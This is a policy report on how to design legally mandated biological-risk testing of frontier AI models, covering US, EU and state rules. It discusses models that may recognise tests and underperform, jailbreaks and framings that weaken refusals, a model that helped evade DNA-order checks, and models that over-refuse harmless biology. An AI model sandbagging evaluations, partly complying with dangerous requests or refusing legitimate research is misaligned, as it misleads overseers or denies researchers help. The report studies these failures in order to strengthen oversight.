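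Refusals can hide capability in the same way. Liu and colleagues worded their instructions for evading DNA checks so that the purpose was hidden, but several leading models recognised it and refused. Refusing is good for safety, but a tester who scores a refusal as zero will underestimate a capable model.

Test scores can also misrepresent a model's everyday behaviour if the model recognises that it is being tested. Test questions often have a tidy format and a list of possible answers, unlike a real user's messy request. A model might respond to those cues by performing worse, or more cautiously, than it would in ordinary use. Testers can make tasks look more like real requests, compare the public version with one that lacks safety training, and look for odd patterns, such as failing easy questions while answering hard ones correctly. It is unclear how much recognition distorts biological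 scores at present, and a good result on these checks doesn't rule out distortion.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has dealt with any of these problems. Epoch found that developers said little about most tests other than the public question sets. Anthropic, for instance, set one threshold at five times the score of people using the internet. Those people scored 25 per cent, which puts the threshold at 125 per cent, and the company didn't explain whether a score could exceed 100. Developers need to keep test content from attackers, but that isn't a reason to leave out the range of possible scores or how hard the testers tried. Epoch found no published information about biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek at the time.

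### Do the fears outrun the evidence?

The laboratory trial strengthened the case of critics such as Peppin and colleagues, who think the warnings go further than the research supports. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in the METR post that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk.

Epoch found that developers' text-based tests leave out the physical skill that comes from practice and hardly measure the difficulty of obtaining a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention. But virologists don't seem to consider physical skill much more important than the other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory. Epoch concluded that the tests made it plausible that AI lets amateurs make biological weapons, but gave no strong evidence that it does. It therefore largely agreed with Anthropic's decision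 to add protections as a precaution.

Righetti replies that the trial examined one scenario, a beginner attempting work that others have already mastered. AI might do more for a team of trained scientists attempting something new. That would be much harder to study, because experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define and the research needs closer oversight. Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that developers and governments should either show that released models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or strengthen the safeguards substantially.

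The critics are right about beginners using models from mid-2025. Their argument doesn't extend to trained people, whom no published laboratory trial seems to have tested, or to the models of 2026. Much of the evidence on the other side comes from SecureBio, which produced the virology test, ABC-Bench and the capability index. Its staff also worked on the novice study and the transcript analysis, and it campaigns for more independent testing. This doesn't make its results wrong, but a government using them to set a legal threshold would want someone else to repeat them.

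### How often would a flag be wrong?

Even a good test will raise many false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose a regulator tests 40 models, of which 4 are dangerous. The test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. On average, it will flag 3.6 of the 4 dangerous models and 3.6 of the 36 harmless ones. Half of the flags are therefore false, although the test classifies 90 per cent of the models correctly.

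If the regulator gave only the flagged models a second test that was equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, that test would flag an average of 3.24 dangerous models and 0.36 harmless ones. Nine in ten of the remaining flags would be correct, but the regulator would miss an average of 0.76 dangerous models instead of 0.4. Two question sets would probably not make independent mistakes, since neither tests laboratory work, so the second test should be of a different kind.

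The balance between correct and false flags also changes as models become more capable. If 20 of the 40 were dangerous, the first test alone would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 2 safe ones.

Nobody knows the equivalents of the 90 and 10 per cent for real biological tests. To calculate them, researchers would need a set of models already known to be dangerous or harmless, and the closest substitute is a laboratory trial. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that developers apply to each model. The first trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for a leading question set, so he considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. The trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory. He limits the proposal to releases that a developer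 can largely reverse, because a trial that finds danger six months later is of little use if the weights are already public.

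## Why require by law what developers already do voluntarily?

The US government can test new AI models before release because developers allow it. The European Union has binding rules, but the United States relies on agreements with individual companies, an executive order and an accord, all of which are voluntary for companies. Advocates of a legal requirement have to show that it would achieve something these arrangements don't.

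### The voluntary system

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, works through agreements with individual developers. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the news site MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with few or no safeguards. NIST doesn't say how many of the evaluations concerned biology.

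A company that gets a bad result decides for itself how to respond, because the agreements provide only for "voluntary product improvements". The public may never hear about the result. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier company. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), by the policy consultant De Mooy, says that in June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

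That was days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate channel for models with advanced hacking abilities. He had called off an earlier signing, reportedly because technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). The requested period of access before release fell from 90 days in the earlier draft to about a month in the final order (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026).

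The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests of cyber capability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which could be well before the public gets it. The order does not mention biology, so a model that could help someone start an epidemic but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

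The section on testing also does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. That limits what officials can do under the order, but Congress could still pass a law. The White House decided to keep the resulting framework secret, and in September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the President to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

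Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They promised four layers of oversight: controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The heads of Microsoft and several other companies attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, so each company picks its own.

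The signatories have since accepted some dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes more of the statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The companies will also announce a timetable for technical controls in areas that include biosecurity, but the stated aim is to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. A company could meet that aim without testing whether its models can help someone make a pathogen.

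### What a legal duty would add

SecureBio, which tests models itself, reports that developers differ in the access they give outside testers, that they often set the scope of the tests, and that nobody has to act on the findings.

Suppose one developer gives outside testers six weeks with a version of its model without safeguards, and another gives them five days with the public version. Both announce that the testers found no serious uplift. The second announcement is much weaker evidence, but a reader can't tell. If the testers do find serious uplift, either company can still release the model. A law could require the same access and the same tests for both companies, so that their results are comparable, and could also require them to respond to the findings.

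Competition is the other reason for a law. If one developer finds a capability of concern and spends two months on better safeguards, a rival that has a similar model and hasn't looked as hard can sell to the first developer's customers in the meantime. The first developer loses money, and the public is hardly safer, because the capability is on sale anyway. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown across the industry, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea, as Sputnik also reports. Executives would have less need to ask their rivals to slow down with them if they thought they could safely do it alone.

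A law might also benefit developers. De Mooy doubts that the present system is really voluntary. She thinks companies probably expect resisting government pressure to hurt them more than complying, and she points to a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models under an export-control order. She wants published criteria, a maximum review period, written reasons and a right of appeal. If the review period ran out, the developer could release the model unless officials cited a legal power to stop it. These rules would restrain the government as well as the companies. The time limit would be a problem for biological evaluations, though, because the only large laboratory trial of novices lasted eight weeks, almost twice as long as the 30 days in the order.

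### The case against, and the replies

The administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, a position the vice president defended at the signing of the accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In the June order, it promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and Trump argues that the United States can't let China take the lead. Several practical objections also underlie this position.

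Rules about AI quickly become outdated. Some laws and bills use the amount of computation in training to determine which models they cover: the threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU AI Act and 10²⁶ in a draft US bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. De Mooy explains that more efficient methods let developers do more with less computation, and that cheap further training can change a model's capabilities without pushing it over the threshold. She would use computation only as a first screen, followed by capability tests, and let an agency update the criteria. Voluntary policy isn't more durable. Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI safety less than fifteen months after it was issued.

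Compulsory testing could also favour large firms, which can easily afford to develop their own tests, unlike start-ups and university laboratories. The government could supply the standard tests that the Johns Hopkins centre wants, so that developers paid only to run them, and could exempt models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous. This would help most small developers of general-purpose models, but it would do less for a small group with a powerful biological model, which would still need staff to deal with the regulator.

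The shortage of qualified testers is harder to overcome. If a law took effect before there were enough of them, developers would have to wait or buy poor tests. The people who write the laws are also short of expertise. According to a review by the Virginia legislature's research arm, described in Radio IQ's *Delegate* (2026), the state's legislative drafting office has "limited technology law expertise". SecureBio expects federal incentives to attract more testers and produce more tests. This is plausible, although SecureBio would itself benefit from the added demand. CAISI carried out more than 40 evaluations in under two years, so a government could start by requiring tests of only the few most capable models, and extend the requirement as more people learn the work.

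Mandatory evaluations could also burden useful research. A developer that fears a penalty may make its model refuse anything that sounds like virology, and a vaccine researcher would lose a useful tool. Regulators can test for excessive refusals too. SecureBio designed its BioTIER test to check both that a model refuses dangerous biology questions, even disguised ones, and that it still answers harmless ones. The present system also burdens researchers. De Mooy notes that universities and health systems depend on frontier models, and that Anthropic's customers lost access without warning during the shutdown.

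The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive details of many models together in federal systems could attract hackers. A mandate would add to the information stored there. The government could reduce the risk by testing models on the developer's premises and keeping only the results, but it would still have to protect those.

### How a duty can reward weak testing

A badly designed mandate could make testing worse. Suppose a law leaves the choice of test to the developer, and requires it to delay release and add safeguards if it finds a capability of concern. A finding costs the developer $100 million in lost sales and extra work. There is a 20 per cent chance that its new model has the capability. The developer can choose between two tests, neither of which gives false alarms:

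| | Thorough test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the test | $3 million | $0.3 million |
| Chance of finding the capability if it is there | 90% | 30% |
| Expected cost of a finding | $18 million | $6 million |
| Total expected cost | $21 million | $6.3 million |
| Chance of releasing the capability unnoticed | 2% | 14% |

The expected cost of a finding is the chance that the model has the capability, times the chance that the test finds it, times $100 million. The weak test saves the developer $14.7 million, of which only $2.7 million comes from its lower price and $12 million comes from its lower chance of finding the capability. A larger penalty for findings would make the weak test even more attractive.

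None of this requires bad faith. A manager may prefer the quicker of two respectable-looking tests, and nobody in the company will see what it missed. Developers also have reasons to test well, including their reputations and the consciences of their staff, but a law shouldn't make them weigh those reasons against $14.7 million.

The threat of lawsuits after a disaster won't reliably remove the financial incentive to use the weak test. That test raises the chance of unknowingly releasing a dangerous model by 12 percentage points, so each such release would have to cost the developer an average of $122.5 million to cancel the saving from using it. If only one in a thousand of these releases led to a disaster, damages for that disaster would have to reach $122.5 billion. The victims would also have to prove which model had helped the attacker.

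The law therefore has to set a minimum effort for testing, including testers' access and time. It also has to penalise a developer that falls short, even if the model turns out to be harmless. If inspectors caught half of all weak tests, the fine in this example would have to exceed $29.4 million. Developers will tend to do only the minimum, so the agency should be able to repeat some of the tests and raise the standard as methods improve.

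A penalty for unsafe release is still necessary, because a company could test thoroughly and ignore the result. But if the penalty applied only to companies that knew of the danger, it would again reward those that hadn't tested for it.

### Purchasing, liability and a seal of approval

A government that isn't ready to impose a general duty could instead set conditions on the models it buys. SecureBio proposes that federal agencies require an independent biological evaluation of any model they buy or deploy. This would avoid a licensing system, and the government has contracts to offer, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs it to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. But an agency that badly wants a model will be tempted to waive the evaluation. The requirement would also have to cover the version sold to the public, or a developer could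 submit a specially restricted model and sell a different one to everyone else. It wouldn't apply to developers that don't want federal contracts.

SecureBio also proposes giving developers some protection from lawsuits, known as a safe harbour, if they submit their models for testing and address the risks that testers identify. The effect would depend on which tests qualify. If any test did, the developer in the example would still choose the weak one and would face less legal risk. If only the thorough test qualified, the developer would choose it as long as the protection was worth more than $14.7 million. Legislators would also have to consider that victims of a disaster might lose their claim to compensation because the developer had followed the rules.

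Virginia is considering independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license to assess AI developers' safety measures. The original bill would have had a state agency issue the licences, according to the Virginia Public Access Project (2026), but legislators reduced it to a study. The reduced bill passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, and the governor signed it in spring 2026, according to a press release from Fathom (2026), a group that welcomed the law.

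The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) gave the commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether such a scheme is feasible, including whether anyone can measure the risks and what it would cost. The scheme's standards concern personal injury and property damage in general, and the act doesn't mention biology. The legislature provided $25,000, according to its *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which is enough to review other people's evidence but not to run a serious biological test. In October the commission's chair, Cliff Hayes, promised AI regulation in the 2027 session, but the subjects he listed for Radio IQ were chatbots, children's safety and privacy.

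SecureBio describes the scheme as voluntary, although the act leaves that open. Developers would submit their systems, and systems that met the standards would earn a seal of approval. A seal works best when buyers care about the danger, as they do with electrical goods that could set fire to their homes. Few people would pay more for a chatbot that can't help a stranger cause an epidemic. The seal would be worth more to developers if federal agencies bought only models that had it, or if it protected developers from lawsuits.

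## How would a required evaluation work, from trigger to report?

A law that penalises careless testing has to define careful testing. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the end of 2026, was voluntary, but it included most of the steps a law would need. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers got access on 26 October and gave OpenAI their first findings on 30 October. OpenAI sent revised versions on 6 November. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November.

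### What starts an evaluation

The obvious trigger for an evaluation is the release of a new model, but a developer can release a more capable model under the same name. In August 2026, OpenAI put a more capable version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI published a new system card, its safety report on a model, and used the month to distinguish the two versions. A law that required tests only for models with new names would not have covered the August version. Lawmakers could instead require developers to run a few quick tests on every update, and a full evaluation if the scores rose by more than a set margin.

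A model can also become more capable without further training if its developer connects it to biological software or laboratory robots. The law should treat each new connection like this as a trigger, along with any decision to offer some customers a version with weaker safeguards. Incidents are another trigger, and might include the theft of a model's weights or the online spread of a method for getting round its safeguards.

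Repeating the evaluation at fixed intervals would catch changes that the other triggers miss, such as users finding better ways to use an old model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, stressed that its hacking tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed only the model's minimum capabilities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Biological tests can also understate what a model can do.

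The law has to set the triggers and the deadline for notifying the agency, because a developer in a hurry will tend to see every update as minor. Testers can decide how much of the evaluation to repeat. If only the filters have changed, they have little reason to retest the model's knowledge of virology.

### Who does the testing

Developers' own teams usually assess a model's capabilities first, then its safeguards. Outside testers can check or add to either assessment, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). Governments increasingly want this outside testing. In its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

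Outside testers still need funding, and developers can provide it. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, but it discloses the payments, refuses any that depend on the results and gives developers no control over its work. Several AI companies also helped pay to develop one of its tests, and it has contracts to build tests for CAISI and the European Commission. Because so few specialists are available, some will probably have to work for both developers and governments. The law should at least settle who chooses the tester and who pays, and require testers to disclose their interests. It can let testers choose their methods, within the minimum requirements.

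One outside tester may not be enough. Three outside assessments of GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities differed. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two pandemic scientists thought the model was weak at inventing new threats. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model detected it was being tested and held back. But Sequitur tested how well the model could run experiments in a simulated laboratory, while the two scientists tested how well it could invent threats, so the results could differ even if the model never held back. Either explanation is a reason to use several testers with different methods.

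### Three versions of one model

OpenAI uses trained refusals and separate filters to guard against biological misuse. SecureBio tested versions of the same model with both safeguards, with only the trained refusals, and with neither. Developers call a version with neither safeguard "railfree".

One test asked the model to help evade the checks on DNA orders:

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Trained refusals | Filters | Requests refused |
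|---|---|---|---|
| Railfree | No | Off | 0% |
| First version without filters | Yes | Off | 2.1% |
| Revised version without filters | Yes | Off | 100% |
| Three versions with full safeguards | Yes | On | 100% |

The second row shows the most important finding. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request even with the filters off, but this one almost never did. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which reduced the direct risk but could still have taught the user a method. The versions with full safeguards refused throughout, so the filters compensated for the weakness. SecureBio still wanted the model itself to refuse, in addition to the filters, because an attacker might bypass the filters and OpenAI might turn them off for trusted customers. OpenAI supplied a revised version after seeing the first findings.

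A tester with only the public version would have seen a perfect score and missed the problem. A tester with only the railfree version would have missed it too, since nobody expects that version to refuse. The law should therefore require access to all three versions.

It should also require the safeguard tests before release. SecureBio ran its main refusal test on an earlier model only after OpenAI had given it to a limited group of trusted organisations. The model refused 66 per cent of the high-risk requests, while the best models refuse over 90 per cent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

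A model needs to be tested again after its developer fixes a fault. It is encouraging if the model now refuses every request in the test that exposed the fault, but the developer might have fixed its response to those requests and little else. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private, gives developers only overall scores and forbids them to train on its tests. A legally required retest should always include tasks the developer hasn't seen, and the developer should certify that the version it releases is the one the testers approved.

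### How hard testers must try

The minimum effort should cover the model's reasoning settings, the tools it can use, the number of attempts at each task and the hours that experts spend trying to get dangerous help from it. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model and found that a harmless-sounding explanation could sometimes weaken its refusals. They did not test systematically for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round safeguards, and SecureBio said this left it unsure whether a determined user could defeat the model's safeguards. A legal minimum should include systematic testing for jailbreaks.

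Developers know their models best and can suggest how to bring out the models' abilities. OpenAI made such suggestions for GPT-6.2 Astra, while SecureBio kept control of the methods. This division of labour is sensible as long as the testers also try their own ideas.

The law also has to settle how testers count refusals. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and answers 8 of the other 10 correctly. Its score is 8 per cent if testers count refusals as failures, 80 per cent if they leave them out, and 98 per cent if they count them as correct to get a cautious upper limit. Testing a version of the model without guardrails avoids most of this problem.

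Refusals can be hard to identify. GPT-5.5's responses to a protein-design task sometimes began with a statement that it couldn't help, then gave much of the answer. Testers should therefore read a sample of the responses as well as count refusals.

### The human comparison

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, on which experts average about 22 per cent. But GPT-5.5 had already outscored every expert who took that test, so comparing newer models with the same people is a poor way to measure further progress. Some of the comparisons also relied on little data. In SecureBio's test of rare specialist knowledge, the only expert GPT-5.5 failed to beat had answered just two questions.

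The law should set a minimum number of people for each comparison group and require them to answer enough of the same questions under stated conditions. The groups should include novices as well as experts, since a model could help either. Testers can reuse the results for other models until the questions change or the comparison stops being informative.

Evaluators can also compare a new model with its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test, but lower on two of the other knowledge tests. With its safeguards removed, it scored 69.8 per cent on evading DNA checks, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8 per cent. SecureBio concluded that the new model was not a distinct leap in biological capabilities. Such a comparison helps evaluators decide whether a new model needs further study, but it doesn't show that the old one was safe.

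### Are three weeks enough?

SecureBio had 18 days between getting access and delivering its final report. That was enough to find a serious weakness, report it, receive a revised version and test it again. SecureBio had less than half that time for GPT-5.5.

That would not be enough time to repeat the eight-week laboratory trial of novices. OpenAI also released the model only four days after the final report. If the revised version had failed, a regulator would have had just those four days to read the evidence, hear the company's reply and decide whether to delay a launch that customers were expecting.

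Three weeks is therefore a reasonable minimum for the standard tests, but the law should add a separate period for the decision, perhaps ten working days. If the developer changes the model during testing, the testing period should restart for any test the change could affect. Otherwise a developer could submit its final version on the last day. Testers could save time by starting with an unfinished version, as long as they repeated the main tests on the final one.

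### The report, and what to leave out of it

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard called STREAM. Each report included useful details that the other two lacked. A legal template would prevent these omissions. It should cover the versions tested, how long the testers had access, the settings and number of attempts, the comparison group, the results and any tests the testers couldn't complete. SecureBio already publishes most of this, including whether limited access affected its judgement.

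The full results may be dangerous, because a detailed account of how a safeguard was bypassed could help someone else bypass it. Canada's AI safety institute recommends "selective disclosure", according to a summary by the UK's AISI, in which evaluators would explain the purpose and methods of a test but withhold hazardous data and the details of successful jailbreaks.

The easiest approach is to write a full report for the regulator and a few people at the developer, shared through a secure system, and a summary for the public. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information before publication, but they can't remove an unfavourable result. If SecureBio withholds something, it says whether the omission affects the conclusions. The law should require both practices and set a deadline for publishing the summary. SecureBio published its summary for GPT-6.2 Astra on 2 December,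 fifteen days after the model's release, which is late for a customer deciding whether to use the model.

Sometimes even the questions are too sensitive to publish. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked the two pandemic scientists to try to draw sensitive, unpublished information about biological threats from a railfree version. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group. OpenAI published only their overall verdict, that the model showed weakness at this kind of work. Keeping the details secret was sensible, but outsiders can't check the verdict or know whether the company would have published a worrying one. A regulator with the right security clearance should be able to read the evidence, and the public summary should give the verdict even if it is worrying.

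Sequitur's test of GPT-6.2 Astra is an example of the safe substitutes that INHR and its co-signatories recommend. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, which meant designing the experiments, operating the instruments, recovering from mistakes and interpreting the data. Nobody guided it once it had started. The work would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory.

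OpenAI also tried a substitute that required no new laboratory work. It collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments supported. Because the results were unpublished, the model couldn't have read them beforehand, but 21 results are too few to measure small differences between models.

A harmless substitute is useful only if success at it is evidence of ability to do the dangerous task. Sequitur's simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which most attackers wouldn't have. OpenAI admits it has not yet set a level at which the results would be worrying. Specialists who know the dangerous work should choose the substitutes, and the law can forbid testers from creating anything that could cause an epidemic.

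### Testing after release

A report on a model's safeguards can go out of date within weeks, because developers adjust them after release. SecureBio tracks these changes with BioTIER, a set of 542 requests written by 15 specialists with doctorates. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sort the requests into three tiers:

- 249 are on the narrow set of highest-risk topics, which a model should refuse for almost everyone.
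- 149 are on research that could be misused, which a model should refuse for the general public but could discuss with verified researchers.
- 144 are on harmless biology, including safe questions close to dangerous topics, which a model should answer.

Marshall and colleagues sent each request ten times to each of 52 models. The refusal rate on the first two tiers ranged from 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also refused almost a quarter of the harmless requests. Most of the models, including the most cautious, answered every request on one high-risk topic. Marshall and colleagues withheld the topic's name so that developers could fix the problem without attackers learning where to look.

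In July 2026 they repeated the test on four models first tested in May. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the first two tiers rose from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, apparently because Google had added a filter. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent, and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2 to 68.0 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8's rate changed by only a tenth of a point, which suggests that the large changes in the other three were more than random variation.

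SecureBio now runs the test regularly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two notable changes in October and early November:

| Model | Should refuse: share refused | Should answer: share answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Steady at about 99% | Rose from 37.3% to 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Fell from 88.5% to about 80% | Steady at 97–99% |

The change to Claude Opus 5.5 took place within a week and made the model more useful to biologists without any obvious loss of safety, although it still refused more than four in ten of the questions it should have answered. Grok 4.7 changed for the worse, by the equivalent of answering about 34 more requests in a set of 398 that it should refuse. Both changes came from the filters around the models, and someone relying on a report from launch day would have missed them.

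BioTIER has limits as a legal test. It records whether a model gives a substantive answer, but not whether the answer is correct or would help anyone do harm. It uses single, plainly worded requests, so a model that does well could still comply over a long conversation, in another language or when jailbroken. Developers could also train their models to recognise the requests, which is why SecureBio withholds some of them.

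It still suits frequent checks, because a regulator could run a test like this through an ordinary account without the developer's help. Monthly runs would be cheap. If the score fell by more than, say, five points, and a repeat test on another day confirmed the fall, the developer could be required to explain the change and undergo a fuller safeguard evaluation. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) already recognises the importance of continuously assessing whether safeguards work.

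Capabilities probably need less frequent checks, since they change mainly with new training, new tools or better techniques. The law could require a check at least every six months, and testers could name an earlier date in their report if a model came close to a threshold.

### A quick screen, or the same tests for everyone?

A regulator could give every model the same full set of tests, or use a cheap screen to decide which models need expensive studies. Marshall and colleagues point to a framework for the second approach, called "Benchmark Early and Red Team Often". They consider studies of real people too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of the model.

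Suppose a regulator oversees 40 models. A screen costs $100,000 per model and an in-depth study costs $2 million, about the price of the laboratory trial. Doing both for every model would cost $84 million. If only eight models needed in-depth study after screening, the total would be $20 million. This would also partly answer Hopkins' objection to broad testing.

Screening reduces the number of studies needed, but a dangerous model that passes the screen never reaches a study, which is the better test. The regulator should therefore set a low score as the trigger for a study and accept that some studies will be unnecessary. It should also study a few of the models that passed. If any of them proved dangerous, the regulator would know that the screen was missing dangerous models, perhaps because a model had recognised the test and held back.

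Choosing the pass mark is harder for the leading models. Most of them already beat the experts on written tests, so a screen based on expert scores would send nearly all of them to in-depth study. A better screen would look for a large gain over the last model studied in depth. If it measured gains from the previous release instead, a developer could advance a long way in small steps without triggering a study. For example, if the trigger were ten points and each release gained three, no release would ever trigger a study, even though the fourth would be twelve points ahead of the last model studied.

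A common set of tests makes developers' results comparable and can reveal a problem that nobody had reason to suspect. GPT-6.2 Astra's capability scores were almost the same as its predecessor's, so a regulator that tested safeguards only after a large gain in capability would have missed the fault in the model's refusals. Every leading model should therefore go through the written tests, the agent tasks and the safeguard tests in all three versions. Laboratory studies should be reserved for large gains and occasional random checks.

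## Where does binding law already require testing?

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to test those models itself and keep them off the market. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on similar models, but these mainly require disclosure. None of the four laws specifies a biological test that every developer must run, or a test result that would require a developer to withhold a model.

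### Which models the EU Act covers

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A systemic risk arises from a model's most powerful capabilities, can spread widely, and significantly affects the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety or society. The risk that a model helps someone cause an epidemic easily fits this definition.

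A regulator can't see the risk in a new model by looking at it, so the EU AI Act starts with the computation used to train it. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's July 2026 text, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and put it over the threshold, although the extra training might not add to its knowledge of virology.

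The presumption can therefore be wrong in either direction, and the Act allows for both errors. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply if the Commission isn't persuaded. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The provider must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

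Designation could cover a model that has become good at virology through cheap further training. But somebody has to notice the change first, and a provider below the threshold has no duty to report it. It is also unclear whether biological AI models count as general-purpose, as *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) points out.

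### What providers must do

*Article 55* gives providers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document that testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

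The article doesn't mention biology, but Recital 110 of the Act does. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act that help courts interpret it but create no duties of their own. This one lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the ways a model can lower barriers to developing weapons. A provider that tested thoroughly for hacking and ignored biology would have a hard time defending itself, but one that gave its model a single set of biology questions could at least argue that it had done what the article requires.

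These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. That grace period covers o3 and the other models that novices used for most of the 2025 laboratory trial. The delay is reasonable for models that developers are about to retire, but less reasonable for any that remain popular.

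### What the Code of Practice adds

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains most of the detail. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups responsible for it. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that neither signs it nor follows an official European standard must show the Commission that it meets its duties in some other adequate way.

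The Code makes it much harder for signatories to avoid assessing biological risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must always assess four risks, whatever else they find, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as one of the four.

The Code also contains several elements that a good evaluation law would need. Signatories run quick tests at trigger points they set in advance, such as a date, an amount of computation or access to a new tool. They carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and another if it changes materially, for example through further training. If the change was deliberate, they must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. A more capable version released under an old name, like the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol, would therefore need a new assessment if the improvement was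 large enough. Signatories also send the AI Office a new report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

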